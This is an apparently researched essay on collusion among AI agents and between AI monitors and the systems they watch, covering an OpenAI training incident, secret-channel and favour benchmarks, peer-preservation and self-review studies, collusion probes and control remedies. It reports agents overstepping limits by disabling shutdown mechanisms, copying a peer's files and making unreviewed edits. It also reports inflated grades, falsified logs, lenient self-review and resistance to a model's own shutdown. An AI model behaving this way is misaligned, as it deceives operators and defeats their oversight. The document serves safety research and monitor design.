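That isolation was incomplete from the start because every agent used the same store. OpenAI says agents in training had been leaving notes there since May. On 27 June, staff following up a security alert found agents using the store as a message board, but decided the test could continue. Heavy traffic crashed the store on 4 July. OpenAI then replaced it, which erased the messages, and fixed the weaknesses it had found. The new store was still shared, and agents were using it to send messages again within two days of the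 replacement. At the time, the managers responsible for security incidents did not understand that the message board existed or why it mattered.

Copies of one model may be especially hard to keep apart, because they tend to look for help in the same places. Other agents had started a different board about five hours before the main one appeared, and the main board's founder didn't know about it. Agents also understood terse messages that would have baffled an outsider. METR suggests this is because they were the same or similar models working on similar tasks. People who want to collude usually have to find each other and agree on a method, but these agents had much less to agree on.

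OpenAI later removed the store from that research environment and at first blocked all outgoing network traffic. It also reports, from its own measurements, that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. This is weak evidence about research settings, where the company deliberately switches safeguards off.

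### Nineteen models and a secret channel

Many of the July agents had tasks they could not finish alone, which gave them a strong reason to seek help. In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) looked for collusion among agents that had no such problem. They gave teams of AI agents a joint job, such as dividing up programming work, transferring hospital patients or scheduling meetings, and told every agent to maximise the team's total score. The agents discussed the job, and then each made its own choices.

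Because the researchers knew how the scoring worked, they could measure how much the team lost, which they call *regret*. If *F* is the team's score, *x\** the best set of choices and *x* the choices the agents made, regret is

*F*(*x\**) − *F*(*x*).

A team can also score badly through incompetence, so the researchers measured who bore the loss. For each agent, they calculated how much more it could have earned by choosing differently while everyone else's choices stayed the same. *Coalition advantage* is the other agents' average shortfall minus the suspected colluders' average shortfall. Suppose two suspects each fall 1 point short, while the other two agents fall short by 4 and 2. The others' average is 3, so the suspects' advantage is 2.

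In the main experiment, Nakamura and colleagues gave two agents a private channel and compared their teams with teams that had only a public channel. They told some pairs to maximise their own combined score and gave others no further instructions. A separate language model rated the messages for collusion from 0 to 5.

| Change compared with teams that had no secret channel | No further instructions | Told to favour the pair |
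|---|---|---|
| Models in which the pair's advantage rose | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Models in which the collusion rating rose by at least 1 | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that most models have some tendency to collude without prompting. The count of 11 out of 19 is weak evidence for this because it includes models with any increase, however small. If the channel made no difference, about half the models would still show an increase, and 11 or more would show one by chance about one time in three. 15 or more would do so only about one time in a hundred.

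An extra channel can also help two agents in innocent ways. In one message that the researchers give as an example of unprompted collusion, an agent claims a task, says why the task suits its skills and suggests that the pair avoid duplicating work, as a good colleague might. The researchers accept that they cannot fully separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having more room to talk. Giving the pair an extra channel that everyone could read would help to separate them.

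Agents instructed to favour themselves often planned in their messages to collude but then made ordinary choices, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". Across the 19 models, pairs whose messages sounded more collusive did not gain a larger advantage and, if anything, gained slightly less. Someone who read only the messages would therefore accuse some pairs that did nothing wrong, and might miss others that sounded harmless but gained at their colleagues' expense.

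Plans can fail because the colluders lack the power to carry them out. In the hospital task, agents trying to wreck the team's result did the most damage when one of them controlled the shared supplies. Poor coordination can also make plans fail. Some pairs tried to influence colleagues by claiming authority or offering to return a favour. In the worst cases, this more than doubled the pair's own losses because both colluders pursued the same task.

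The researchers report that reading the secret messages and checking agents' claims against reliable information each significantly reduced collusion. Their measurements assume the auditor already knows which agents might be colluding, which OpenAI did not know in July. The researchers also did not measure whether the models realised they were being tested. A model that realised this might behave unusually well, or might take the secret channel as a hint about what the researchers wanted.

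### Favours while the reviewer is away

Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026), in *The Helpful Agent Problem*, studied agents with no secret channel and no instruction to collude. Two agents, Alice and Bob, work on the same codebase, each with its own task and score. Alice's task requires changing a file that belongs to Bob, but the system prevents her from editing it. Her instructions are to send such requests to a reviewer, who approves only changes that don't harm other teams.

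In the main benchmark, FavorBench, the reviewer answers during two warm-up tasks and is unavailable for the next ten. Bob can still edit his own file. If he makes the change Alice needs without review, the researchers call it a *favour*. He gets nothing for it, and Alice can never repay him because she is always the one who needs help.

Some of the tasks are traps. Alice might need to fetch 1,000 records at once, but a shared setting allows only 100. If Bob raises the shared limit, he breaks a service belonging to a team outside the conversation. He could instead add a separate limit for Alice, and every trap has a similar safe solution. Each trap is paired with an otherwise identical task in which the obvious change harms nobody. To confirm that a favour caused the damage, the researchers undid only that favour and checked whether the other team's service worked again.

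At least one favour occurred in 58.8 per cent of runs across four models. On trap tasks, 43.7 per cent of completed favours harmed the absent team. The warm-up requests were harmless in some runs and traps in others, so in the trap runs the agents saw the reviewer reject harmful changes.

| Model | Tasks with a favour, harmless warm-up | Tasks with a favour, trap warm-up | Trap favours that did harm, harmless warm-up | Trap favours that did harm, trap warm-up |
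|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 70% | 67% | 50% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60% | 42% | 70% | 52% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 43% | 34% | 75% | 43% |
| Claude-Sonnet-5.5 | 29% | 29% | 0% | 1% |

Choudhury and colleagues also adapted CooperBench, a benchmark built from real software projects. In their version, favours appeared in 95 per cent of runs for every model. This version had no absent team, so they could not measure harm.

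Bob often acted without being asked. About half of the favours on FavorBench followed a message that Alice had addressed only to the reviewer. Bob refused outright in only 1.4 per cent of tasks. When he did not help, he usually did nothing or approved of the change without making it.

The favours disappeared when the reviewer stayed available throughout, and Alice completed 93 per cent of her tasks, compared with 54 per cent when the reviewer was away. The agents were evidently not avoiding review in general. But the experiment left them few alternatives when the reviewer was away. Alice could hardly ever finish without Bob, and she could not wait for the reviewer to return, as a human colleague could, because the reviewer never came back. The error message Alice received when she tried to edit the file may also have prompted the favour, since it named Bob as the file's owner.

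### Rules for the one who helps

The researchers tried several remedies on GPT-6-Luna, with 20 runs of each. The last four rows of the table come from runs that contained only traps.

| Condition | Tasks with a favour | Trap favours that did harm |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 86% | 45% |
| Agents may send requests only to the reviewer | 61% | 44% |
| Agents may edit only what their own task requires | 0% | – |
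| No shared channel | 20% | 33% |
| No remedy, traps only | 78% | 44% |
| Penalty for harming the absent team | 71% | 24% |
| List of recently edited files after a failure | 83% | 26% |
| Exact cause of each failure | 87% | 21% |

Telling agents to send requests only to the reviewer stopped Alice from asking Bob for help, but it didn't restrict Bob, who could still read her messages to the reviewer and often did the work anyway. A rule that agents should edit only what their own task requires ended the favours completely, but it also left Alice unable to finish while the reviewer was away.

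Because Bob obeyed that second rule, "collusion" is a doubtful description of what he was doing before. He had permission to edit his file, and nobody had told him not to do it for Alice. He also could not see the damage, because the tests he could run still passed after a harmful change. Once he was told about the damage, he kept helping but chose safer ways to do it, which a colluder who knew about the harm and did not care would have had no reason to do. Multiplying the two columns gives about 34 harmful favours per 100 trap tasks with no remedy, 17 with the penalty and 18 when Bob learned the exact cause of each failure. The feedback therefore prevented about as much harm as the penalty, and Alice finished 84 per cent of her tasks instead of 71.

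Bob also stopped helping when turns were scarce. He did favours on 86 per cent of tasks when he had 15 turns to complete each one, 43 per cent when he had eight, and none when he had four. When the researchers told him to help if he could, he did favours on 87 per cent of tasks even with four turns, so he was still capable of helping.

Designers can therefore prevent many unreviewed favours by telling agents plainly what they may change. This would not have been enough in July, when the agents knew they were outside their task and carried on. It also may not work as well on other models, since the researchers tested the remedies only on GPT-6-Luna.

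The word "collusion" can make such behaviour sound more deliberate than the evidence shows. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, uses it for a pattern of behaviour and its effects, without implying that the agents intend anything. This definition is sensible for counting incidents, because the absent team suffers the same damage whatever Bob intended. But intent, or whatever corresponds to it in a language model, matters when choosing a remedy. Better information helps an agent that does harm by accident, but might only help a deliberate colluder hide the harm.

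### What changes over a long interaction

Human colluders usually need time to learn to trust each other. AI agents can also cooperate more over time, though not always because they have come to trust each other. In the experiment with GPT-6-Luna, Bob did a favour in 65 per cent of runs on the first task without a reviewer, and in 85 to 95 per cent from the fourth such task onwards. Alice could not repay him, so the prospect of future favours, which held the lysine cartel together, cannot explain the rise. The agents may have learned that the reviewer would not answer.

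Remembering earlier tasks had no consistent effect on how often agents did favours. On CooperBench, Choudhury and colleagues compared agents that kept the history of their interaction with agents that started each task without it. The history raised Gemini's rate from 71 to 87.5 per cent, lowered GPT-6-Luna's from 61 to 56 per cent, and left DeepSeek's almost unchanged.

Xinrui Shi, Yanzhe Zhang and Diyi Yang studied the question directly in *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (2026). According to Choudhury and colleagues' summary, agents can start breaking a task's rules after repeated interactions, even if nobody has told them to misbehave. How the rules are worded and whether agents see other agents' behaviour can both make a substantial difference. This agrees with the FavorBench results, where agents helped much less often once they could not see each other's messages.

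If agents learn to collude during an interaction, erasing its history might stop them. In Cahyono's checking game, erasing the history stopped the collusion when the reward had also ended, but while the reward lasted, new pairs often colluded as well. OpenAI had a similar experience in July after erasing its agents' messages. It still gave the agents impossible tasks and a shared store, and its research model had already trained alongside agents that used a message board.

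## AI monitors and the AI systems they watch

The AI agents in the July 2026 incident were not assigned to watch one another, but many AI systems are. Developers use one model to review another's code, grade its answers or judge whether its next action is safe, because AI agents produce far more work than people can read. The operator who relies on the review is the principal, the system doing the work is the agent, and the reviewing model is the monitor. The agent and the monitor are sometimes copies of the same model, since a developer may want its best model for both jobs. Researchers in the field of *AI control* design ways to use AI systems safely even if the systems are untrustworthy, and many of their designs include such a monitor.

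An AI monitor and the agent it watches might favour each other over the operator, who would receive clean reports, as Enron's shareholders did.

### Why a monitor might keep quiet

The argument that AI monitors will collude has three premises. The first is that the monitor recognises an interest it shares with the agent. A shared interest here means that the behaviour of both systems tends towards the same result, other than an accurate report, such as keeping AI systems running. It needn't involve feelings. The argument fails if training has given the monitor no such tendency, but a copy of the monitor will share any that it does have.

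To collude, the monitor must also expect the agent to act on their shared interest. Hiding an agent's misconduct is risky if the agent might confess or report the monitor. Human colluders learn what to expect from each other through repeated dealings, but a monitor that is a copy of the agent may not need them, because it can predict the agent's conduct by working out what it would do in the agent's place.

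Finally, the monitor must gain more from silence than it risks. Suppose that hiding something is worth 100 to the agent, and that the monitor expects to lose 60 by hiding it. An ordinary monitor will want at least 60 in return. But a monitor that values each unit of the agent's gain at *s* units gains 100*s* without receiving anything, so it benefits from silence whenever *s* is above 0.6. For a copy with exactly the same aims, *s* is 1. A monitor and agent with the same aims also avoid the loss that occurs when human colluders compensate each other with favours. In Tirole's 1992 model, that loss was the principal's only protection.

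If any premise fails, there is no side deal, but the operator may still get a lenient report because of bias or shared mistakes.

### Drexler's case for many different systems

The engineer K. Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that designers can readily avoid collusion, even among systems far more capable than people. He restated the case in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025). He thinks people imagine a united group of AIs facing humanity because they assume that intelligence must take the form of an agent. A large project could instead use competing models to propose plans, other models to criticise them, people to choose among them, and specialised systems to carry out each step and check the results. The answers could be trustworthy even if no single component was, as long as the components did not collude.

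Drexler lists conditions that make collusion easier or harder, and gives an ordinary engineering reason for choosing the harder ones.

| Collusion is easier with | Collusion is harder with | Why designers might want the second anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Few systems | Many systems | Several proposals give better answers than one |
| A plan that works even if some refuse | A plan that fails if anyone refuses | Several critics catch more bad answers |
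| Similar histories and aims | Different histories and opposed aims | Proposing and criticising are different jobs |
| Free communication | A few narrow channels | Fewer connections mean fewer unwanted dependencies |
| Repeated decisions that all can see | Single decisions, mostly hidden | A fixed model with no memory gives stable results |
| Shared knowledge of the situation | Little knowledge of the situation | Each system needs only the facts for its own task |

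Suppose each of twenty critics has a 90 per cent chance of letting a deceptive answer pass, and any one of them can expose it. If they decide independently, the answer gets past all twenty only about 12 per cent of the time, but if they are copies that always respond alike, it gets past them 90 per cent of the time. Drexler's argument therefore depends more on how different the critics are than on how many there are.

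Letting any critic raise the alarm also leads to false alarms. If each of the twenty critics wrongly objects to 2 per cent of honest answers, about a third of those answers will draw at least one objection, and someone has to sort out which objections are real. A critic whose job is to find faults may also invent them, as a human monitor may when the principal pays for bad news without demanding proof. Drexler's arrangement should work best when a critic can point to something checkable, such as a line of code that fails.

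Critics reply that designers cannot expect systems much more intelligent than themselves to behave as the design intends. If twenty such systems would all do better by cooperating, they have a reason to look for a way, and may find one that no human had considered. Even two systems with unrelated goals could both prefer dividing the world's resources between them to being switched off. The systems might also predict each other's decisions well enough to cooperate without contact, while people could not predict those decisions and so could not join the bargain. On this view, setting the systems against each other works only if their goals are exact opposites, and nobody knows how to train goals that precisely.

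Drexler thinks this objection wrongly treats every capable system as a mind with plans of its own. A model can be extremely good at designing a part or finding a flaw without pursuing anything beyond the task. He also wants a much more rigorous argument than a general appeal to intelligence before anyone abandons a promising approach. Others add that a coalition of AI systems would be unstable, since its members would expect to fight over the gains, and some might do better by siding with humans.

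The disagreement is mostly about whether very capable systems will have goals beyond their tasks, and experiments on today's models can't settle it. An intermediate position is that Drexler's argument holds for large, carefully designed groups but not for two systems with few constraints, where collusion may become more likely as the systems become more capable. A monitor watching a copy of itself is the smallest and most uniform group possible, so even if Drexler is right, his argument gives an operator little reason to trust that arrangement.

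### Models that grade a peer

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), by Yujin Potter, Dawn Song and colleagues, uses the term *peer preservation* for one model acting to prevent another's shutdown. The paper describes experiments with eight leading models in a fictional company. Each model had to grade another model or manage the server that held it, and doing the job properly would lead to the other model's shutdown. Nobody told the models to prevent the shutdown.

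*Peer Preservation in LLMs* (2026), an independent replication, describes the grading tasks. In one, the model summarised a year of steady financial losses, for which the company's guidelines required the lowest grade. In another, it scored 20 of the other model's answers, which the researchers had chosen to fall below the passing mark. The model also learned how well the two models had worked together, summed up in a trust score of 9.5 out of 10 for a good partner, 5.2 for a mixed one and 2.1 for a bad one.

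All eight models protected the other model in some way, such as by inflating its grades, switching off the shutdown mechanism or copying its files to another server. They did this even for bad partners, but more often for good ones. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reported that Gemini 3 Flash switched off the shutdown mechanism for a good partner in 99.7 per cent of trials. Gemini 3 Pro copied its partner's files in up to 97 per cent. These are the highest rates and are not typical. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to refuse the task openly and call the shutdown unethical. An open refusal is much less of a problem for an operator than a false grade, because she knows about it.

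The replication covered five of the models, with 50 runs for each combination of model, task and partner. In most tasks, protection again rose with the quality of the past relationship. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original figures, but some rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. When Potter and Song's team reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same set-up, their own results changed too, perhaps because Google had altered the model. An operator who rents a monitor from another company may therefore find that it behaves differently a month after she tests it.

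The replication's most useful control replaced the AI partner with a human employee who would lose his job if the grade was too low. Across four models, the difference between protecting the human and protecting the AI was not significant. With 50 runs per condition, the comparisons could easily miss a ten-point gap, but they do not support the idea that these models are especially loyal to other AI systems. The models may just avoid harming anyone they have read about, whether human or AI.

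Where the replicators studied the models' written reasoning, the models did not inflate grades or save files simply because they misunderstood their orders. In 99 per cent of the transcripts in which Kimi K2.5 misbehaved, it noted the conflict with its instructions and gave a reason for going ahead, though the researchers used another model, GPT-4.1-mini, to sort those transcripts. In the Qwen3.5 family, larger models generally protected their partners less than smaller ones did, so the tendency does not always grow with capability.

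The presence of another model can also affect how a model responds to its own shutdown. In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* (2026), Yang had four models evaluate themselves with and without information about a peer. GPT-4o resisted its own shutdown in 1 per cent of runs without the information and 43 per cent with it. Gemini 3 Flash resisted in 2 per cent without it and 83 per cent with it. Yang also found three patterns of response to shutdown decisions: overriding the decision, refusing on principle and complying fully.

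Critics suspect that the way researchers write such tests produces the results. Google DeepMind reported in March 2026 that earlier findings of models scheming to save themselves came largely from instructions that stressed how important the model's goal was. Without that language, the scheming almost disappeared. Song told Kahn that her team's instructions contained no such language. Even without such language, a model that finds a trust score of 9.5 in the same files as a shutdown rule may treat the situation as a story about friendship and continue it as expected. *Why AI Peer-Preservation Is the Alignment Problem Companies Are Not Ready For* reports that critics also suggested the models may have recognised a simulation, and quotes Potter as saying that the team never claimed the models had a "genuine peer-preservation motivation".

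An operator receives an inflated grade whatever the cause, but the cause affects how often she should expect one. Few real companies would tell a monitor that it had a warm relationship with the system it was grading and that a bad grade would end that system's existence. Operators can reduce the risk by leaving both facts out of the instructions, much as examiners mark papers without seeing the candidates' names.

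The grading resembles capture more than collusion, since the models were lenient although nobody offered them anything. The other model did nothing during the test and could not reciprocate, so "collusion" is a poor word for most of this.

### Models that review their own work

A monitor can also be too lenient toward its own work. Researchers had models rate the same action in a fresh conversation and as a follow-up, after the action had appeared in the conversation as the model's own. In the follow-up, models rated their actions as less risky and their code as more correct, and they approved insecure code more often.

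One measure of a code reviewer is the chance that it will rate a correct piece of code above an incorrect one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Models scored 0.99 when they reviewed recorded code from another source, but 0.89 when they reviewed code they had just written, in the same response. In tasks where models operated a computer, a model sometimes rated the risk of an action it had apparently just taken as 0 out of 10, although it had rated the same action 9 or 10 in a fresh conversation. Such reversals were rare, but five to ten times as common as reversals in the other direction.

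This is bias rather than collusion, since there is no second party to adjust to. It also doesn't seem to depend on the model recognising an ally. The bias depended on whether the code appeared in the conversation as the model's own earlier turn, and telling the model that it had written the code made little difference. Giving the models more room to reason did not reliably reduce the bias.

An operator can easily fix this by copying the work into a new conversation before asking for a review. But she may not realise that she needs to, because a developer who tests a monitor on a fixed collection of other models' work will see the score of 0.99 but not the 0.89.

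Starting a fresh conversation does not remove mistakes that come from a model's training. If a model doesn't recognise a security flaw when it writes code, it will probably also miss the flaw when it reviews the code. Two monitors that each miss 10 per cent of flaws will together miss only 1 per cent if their mistakes are independent, but the full 10 per cent if they are copies that make the same mistakes.

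### What an operator can do that a shareholder cannot

AI monitors may be easier to corrupt than human ones in one respect, because a monitor that was a copy of the agent and shared its aims would not need payment to collude. But the operator has powers over AI monitors that no company has over its auditors. The operator can erase a monitor's memory after every review, control what it reads, replace it with another developer's model, and repeat a test thousands of times.

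Repeating reviews many times helps because a monitor's leniency towards its own copies can be slight. Suppose a monitor misses 10 per cent of the flaws in other models' work and 12 per cent of those in work by its own copies. An operator would need about 3,800 reviews of each kind to detect that difference reliably. A software company could run them in a day or so, whereas Anderson and Heaton needed twelve years of Philadelphia murder cases to compare about 3,000 defendants. The company could also run a test that nobody could use to measure an FAA official's attitude to Boeing. It could show the monitor the same flawed work several times, labelled as coming from a copy, a rival's model or a person, and the monitor would have no record of having seen it before.

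An operator can also plant flaws to deter a monitor that weighs risks from staying silent. Suppose silence about a copy's real misconduct is worth 70 to the monitor, and it loses 300 if the misconduct turns out to be a test. Silence has a negative expected value once tests make up more than 70/370, or about 19 per cent, of the misconduct it sees. If the agent really misbehaves in one task out of 1,000, the operator needs to plant only one case in every 4,000 tasks to bring the share of tests to 20 per cent. The Gujarat experiment needed many more repeat measurements because nobody could plant pollution.

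These powers have limits. The planted cases have to look real, and models can sometimes tell when they are being tested. The loss of 300 has to correspond to something that affects the monitor's behaviour, such as replacement or retraining, and nobody knows how much weight today's models give to either. Erasing memory removes what a model has learned during its work but not the habits it acquired in training. An operator also cannot cut off all contact between the monitor and the agent, because the monitor has to read the agent's work.

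Replacing one of the models helps only to the extent that the new one differs from the other. Even models from different developers may share much of their training text. An operator can measure how much their mistakes overlap by giving both models the same flawed work and counting the flaws that both miss. If each model misses 10 per cent of the flaws and both miss the same 6 per cent, they share most of their mistakes, and the second model adds less protection than its separate origin suggests.

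### Detectors that recognise the instruction

An operator with full access to a model can also examine its *activations*, the internal numbers it produces as it writes. A *probe* is a small program trained to recognise a pattern in them, such as one that accompanies lying. In published tests, a probe distinguished colluding groups of agents from honest ones almost perfectly. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, found three faults in how researchers test such probes.

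Mohsin and Rahman simulated 2,500 committee meetings in which three to eight agents, all copies of one small open model, discussed a case for four rounds and then voted. The evidence supported one of two options. In some meetings, one or more agents received a secret instruction to steer the group towards the other option. If several agents received it, they also had a private channel. In earlier tests, all agents with such an instruction had colluded and all the others had been honest, so a detector could succeed by spotting the instruction. Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the same instruction and refused it.

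Each score below is the chance that a detector will rank a colluder above an innocent agent, except in the first row, where the detector ranks whole meetings.

| Detector | Compared with | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Rule that looks for votes for the wrong option, applied after the vote | Meetings without successful collusion | 0.99 |
| Published type of probe | Agents that refused | 0.46 |
| Mohsin and Rahman's strongest probe | Agents that refused | 1.00 |
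| The same probe, with the instruction removed from the text | Agents that refused | 0.61 |
| Probe trained on agents' free choices, instruction removed | Agents that refused | 0.73 |

The first row shows the problem with running a collusion detector after a meeting's vote. Researchers had counted collusion as successful if the colluders voted for the wrong option, so a detector given the votes was also given the answer. The same detector found nothing when it was run before the vote.

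Another published design also had the second fault, detecting the secret instruction to collude rather than the decision to follow it. When Mohsin and Rahman rebuilt the design, it flagged 88 per cent of agents that colluded and 85 per cent of those that received the instruction but refused, compared with 19 per cent of agents that received no secret instruction. An operator who acted on those alarms would punish agents for receiving the instruction, even if they had disobeyed it.

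Researchers had also shown that probes do better than monitors that only read the conversation. This is weaker evidence for probes than it seems, because the conversation often contains no evidence of collusion. In 57 per cent of the attempts, no colluder argued publicly for the wrong option before the vote. Even a program given every agent's public position in every round caught only 5 per cent of attempts when allowed one false alarm per hundred innocent meetings.

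To find out whether a probe can detect the decision to collude, Mohsin and Rahman gave agents identical instructions and let them choose whether to do it. A probe trained on those choices caught 45 per cent of attempts at the same 1 per cent false-alarm rate. But collusion may be rare. If 100 groups in 100,000 collude, the probe will catch about 45 of them and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 23 will be real. The probe could still help choose which groups to examine more closely.

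In another experiment, the researchers trained the collusive goal into some agents rather than stating it in their instructions. Their strongest probe distinguished these agents from others almost perfectly. But at the earlier alarm threshold, it also raised false alarms in 21 to 28 per cent of the meetings where no agent had the goal. The probe trained on free choices raised no false alarms in those meetings but detected only 14 per cent of the groups with the goal.

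All of these agents were instructed or deliberately trained to collude. Operators worry more about collusion that nobody asked for, and the early evidence on detecting it with probes is discouraging. Mohsin and Rahman's probe did no better than guessing on recordings from Shi, Zhang and Yang's study, in which agents had begun to collude by themselves. A simple program that counted words scored 0.89, because those agents discussed what they were doing in plain language. For now, operators should probably read the messages before trying anything more advanced.

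### Human remedies for AI systems

Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, took five kinds of remedy people use against collusion and proposed an AI version of each. They describe their work as conceptual and did not test the proposals.

| Human remedy | Proposed AI version | A main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions, such as fines and exclusion from contracts | Lower reward scores, loss of tools, removal from the system | Finding out which component caused the collusion |
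| Leniency and rewards for whistleblowers | Immunity for the first agent to report, and agents that earn rewards for reporting others | False reports, and agents that don't represent what they do as collusion |
| Monitoring and audits | Complete logs, overseer models, random audits | Shared training can look like coordination |
| Market design, such as sealed bids | One-off decisions, changing identities, a mix of models | Useful cooperation suffers too |
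| Governance, such as rotating inspectors | Separate oversight teams, rotating models, gradual release, an off switch | Millions of interactions are too many for people to review |

Of the measures used against collusion among people, sanctions change most when applied to AI systems. A fine works on a company because the company wants money. A lower score works on a program that is still learning, and Idowu and colleagues cite a simulation by Chica and colleagues in which pricing programs colluded less when the penalty for charging above the market average was higher. But a score doesn't affect a language model that has finished training unless its developer trains it again.

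Idowu and colleagues see attribution as the main obstacle to sanctions. Investigators could trace the lysine quotas to named executives, but nobody can easily say which part of a network, or which stage of its training, produced a collusive habit. This is a serious problem for a court deciding whether the developer, the company that adapted the model or the customer should pay. It is less serious for an operator who only wants honest reviews, because she can replace a monitor without proving guilt. If she cannot tell whether the monitor or the agent is at fault, she can replace both.

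A related problem is that a developer whose model has a bad record could change the model by 1 per cent, rename it and start again. Idowu and colleagues call it an open question how much a model must change before it counts as a new one. The answer matters most in a marketplace where agents from many companies meet and judge one another by reputation. It matters less to an operator who runs every agent herself, because she knows which model each one uses and can keep that model's record under any name she chooses.

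A leniency programme may fail with copies of the same model for a reason that Idowu and colleagues don't discuss. In the example of two firms under investigation, each expected to lose 30 if both stayed silent and 50 if both confessed, but did better to confess whatever the other did. Two copies that expect to make the same choice will compare only 30 with 50 and stay silent. Idowu and colleagues insist that the first to report must get the largest benefit, but that rule fails here. Sparing every agent that confesses would reduce the loss from a joint confession from 50 to zero, so both copies would do better by confessing. That might encourage more collusion, as generous discounts can among companies. It is uncertain whether any current model reasons about its copies in this way.

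Idowu and colleagues warn that agents rewarded for whistleblowing could file false reports against competitors, or take turns colluding and confessing to collect the reward. An operator therefore has to be able to verify each report, and if she can do that easily, she may not need the whistleblower.

Audits seem the most promising of the five. An operator can keep every message and action, run an episode again and see what changes. This can help distinguish coordination from correlated error, which Idowu and colleagues regard as the basic difficulty in monitoring AI systems. If two agents still make the same choice after the operator removes all contact between them, they are probably not adjusting to each other. The logs must be stored where the agents can't alter them, since some of the agents in July falsified their own records.

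The proposals for market design largely agree with Drexler's list, but Idowu and colleagues give more attention to the drawbacks. Agents that cannot talk freely cannot help each other with legitimate work, and they may be unable to report a colluder. Some of the governance proposals are easier to adopt because they apply to people. For example, the team that tries to improve an agent's performance should not also decide how suspicious its behaviour must be to trigger an alarm. Boeing's managers had a similar conflict of interest when they supervised the engineers who approved the company's aircraft on the FAA's behalf.

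Several of the remedies use AI systems as overseers, and Idowu and colleagues acknowledge that agents might manipulate or corrupt these overseers too. Adding another model to watch the overseer leaves the same problem, because that model might also be corrupted. At some point the operator has to check a report against something she already knows, such as a flaw she planted herself.
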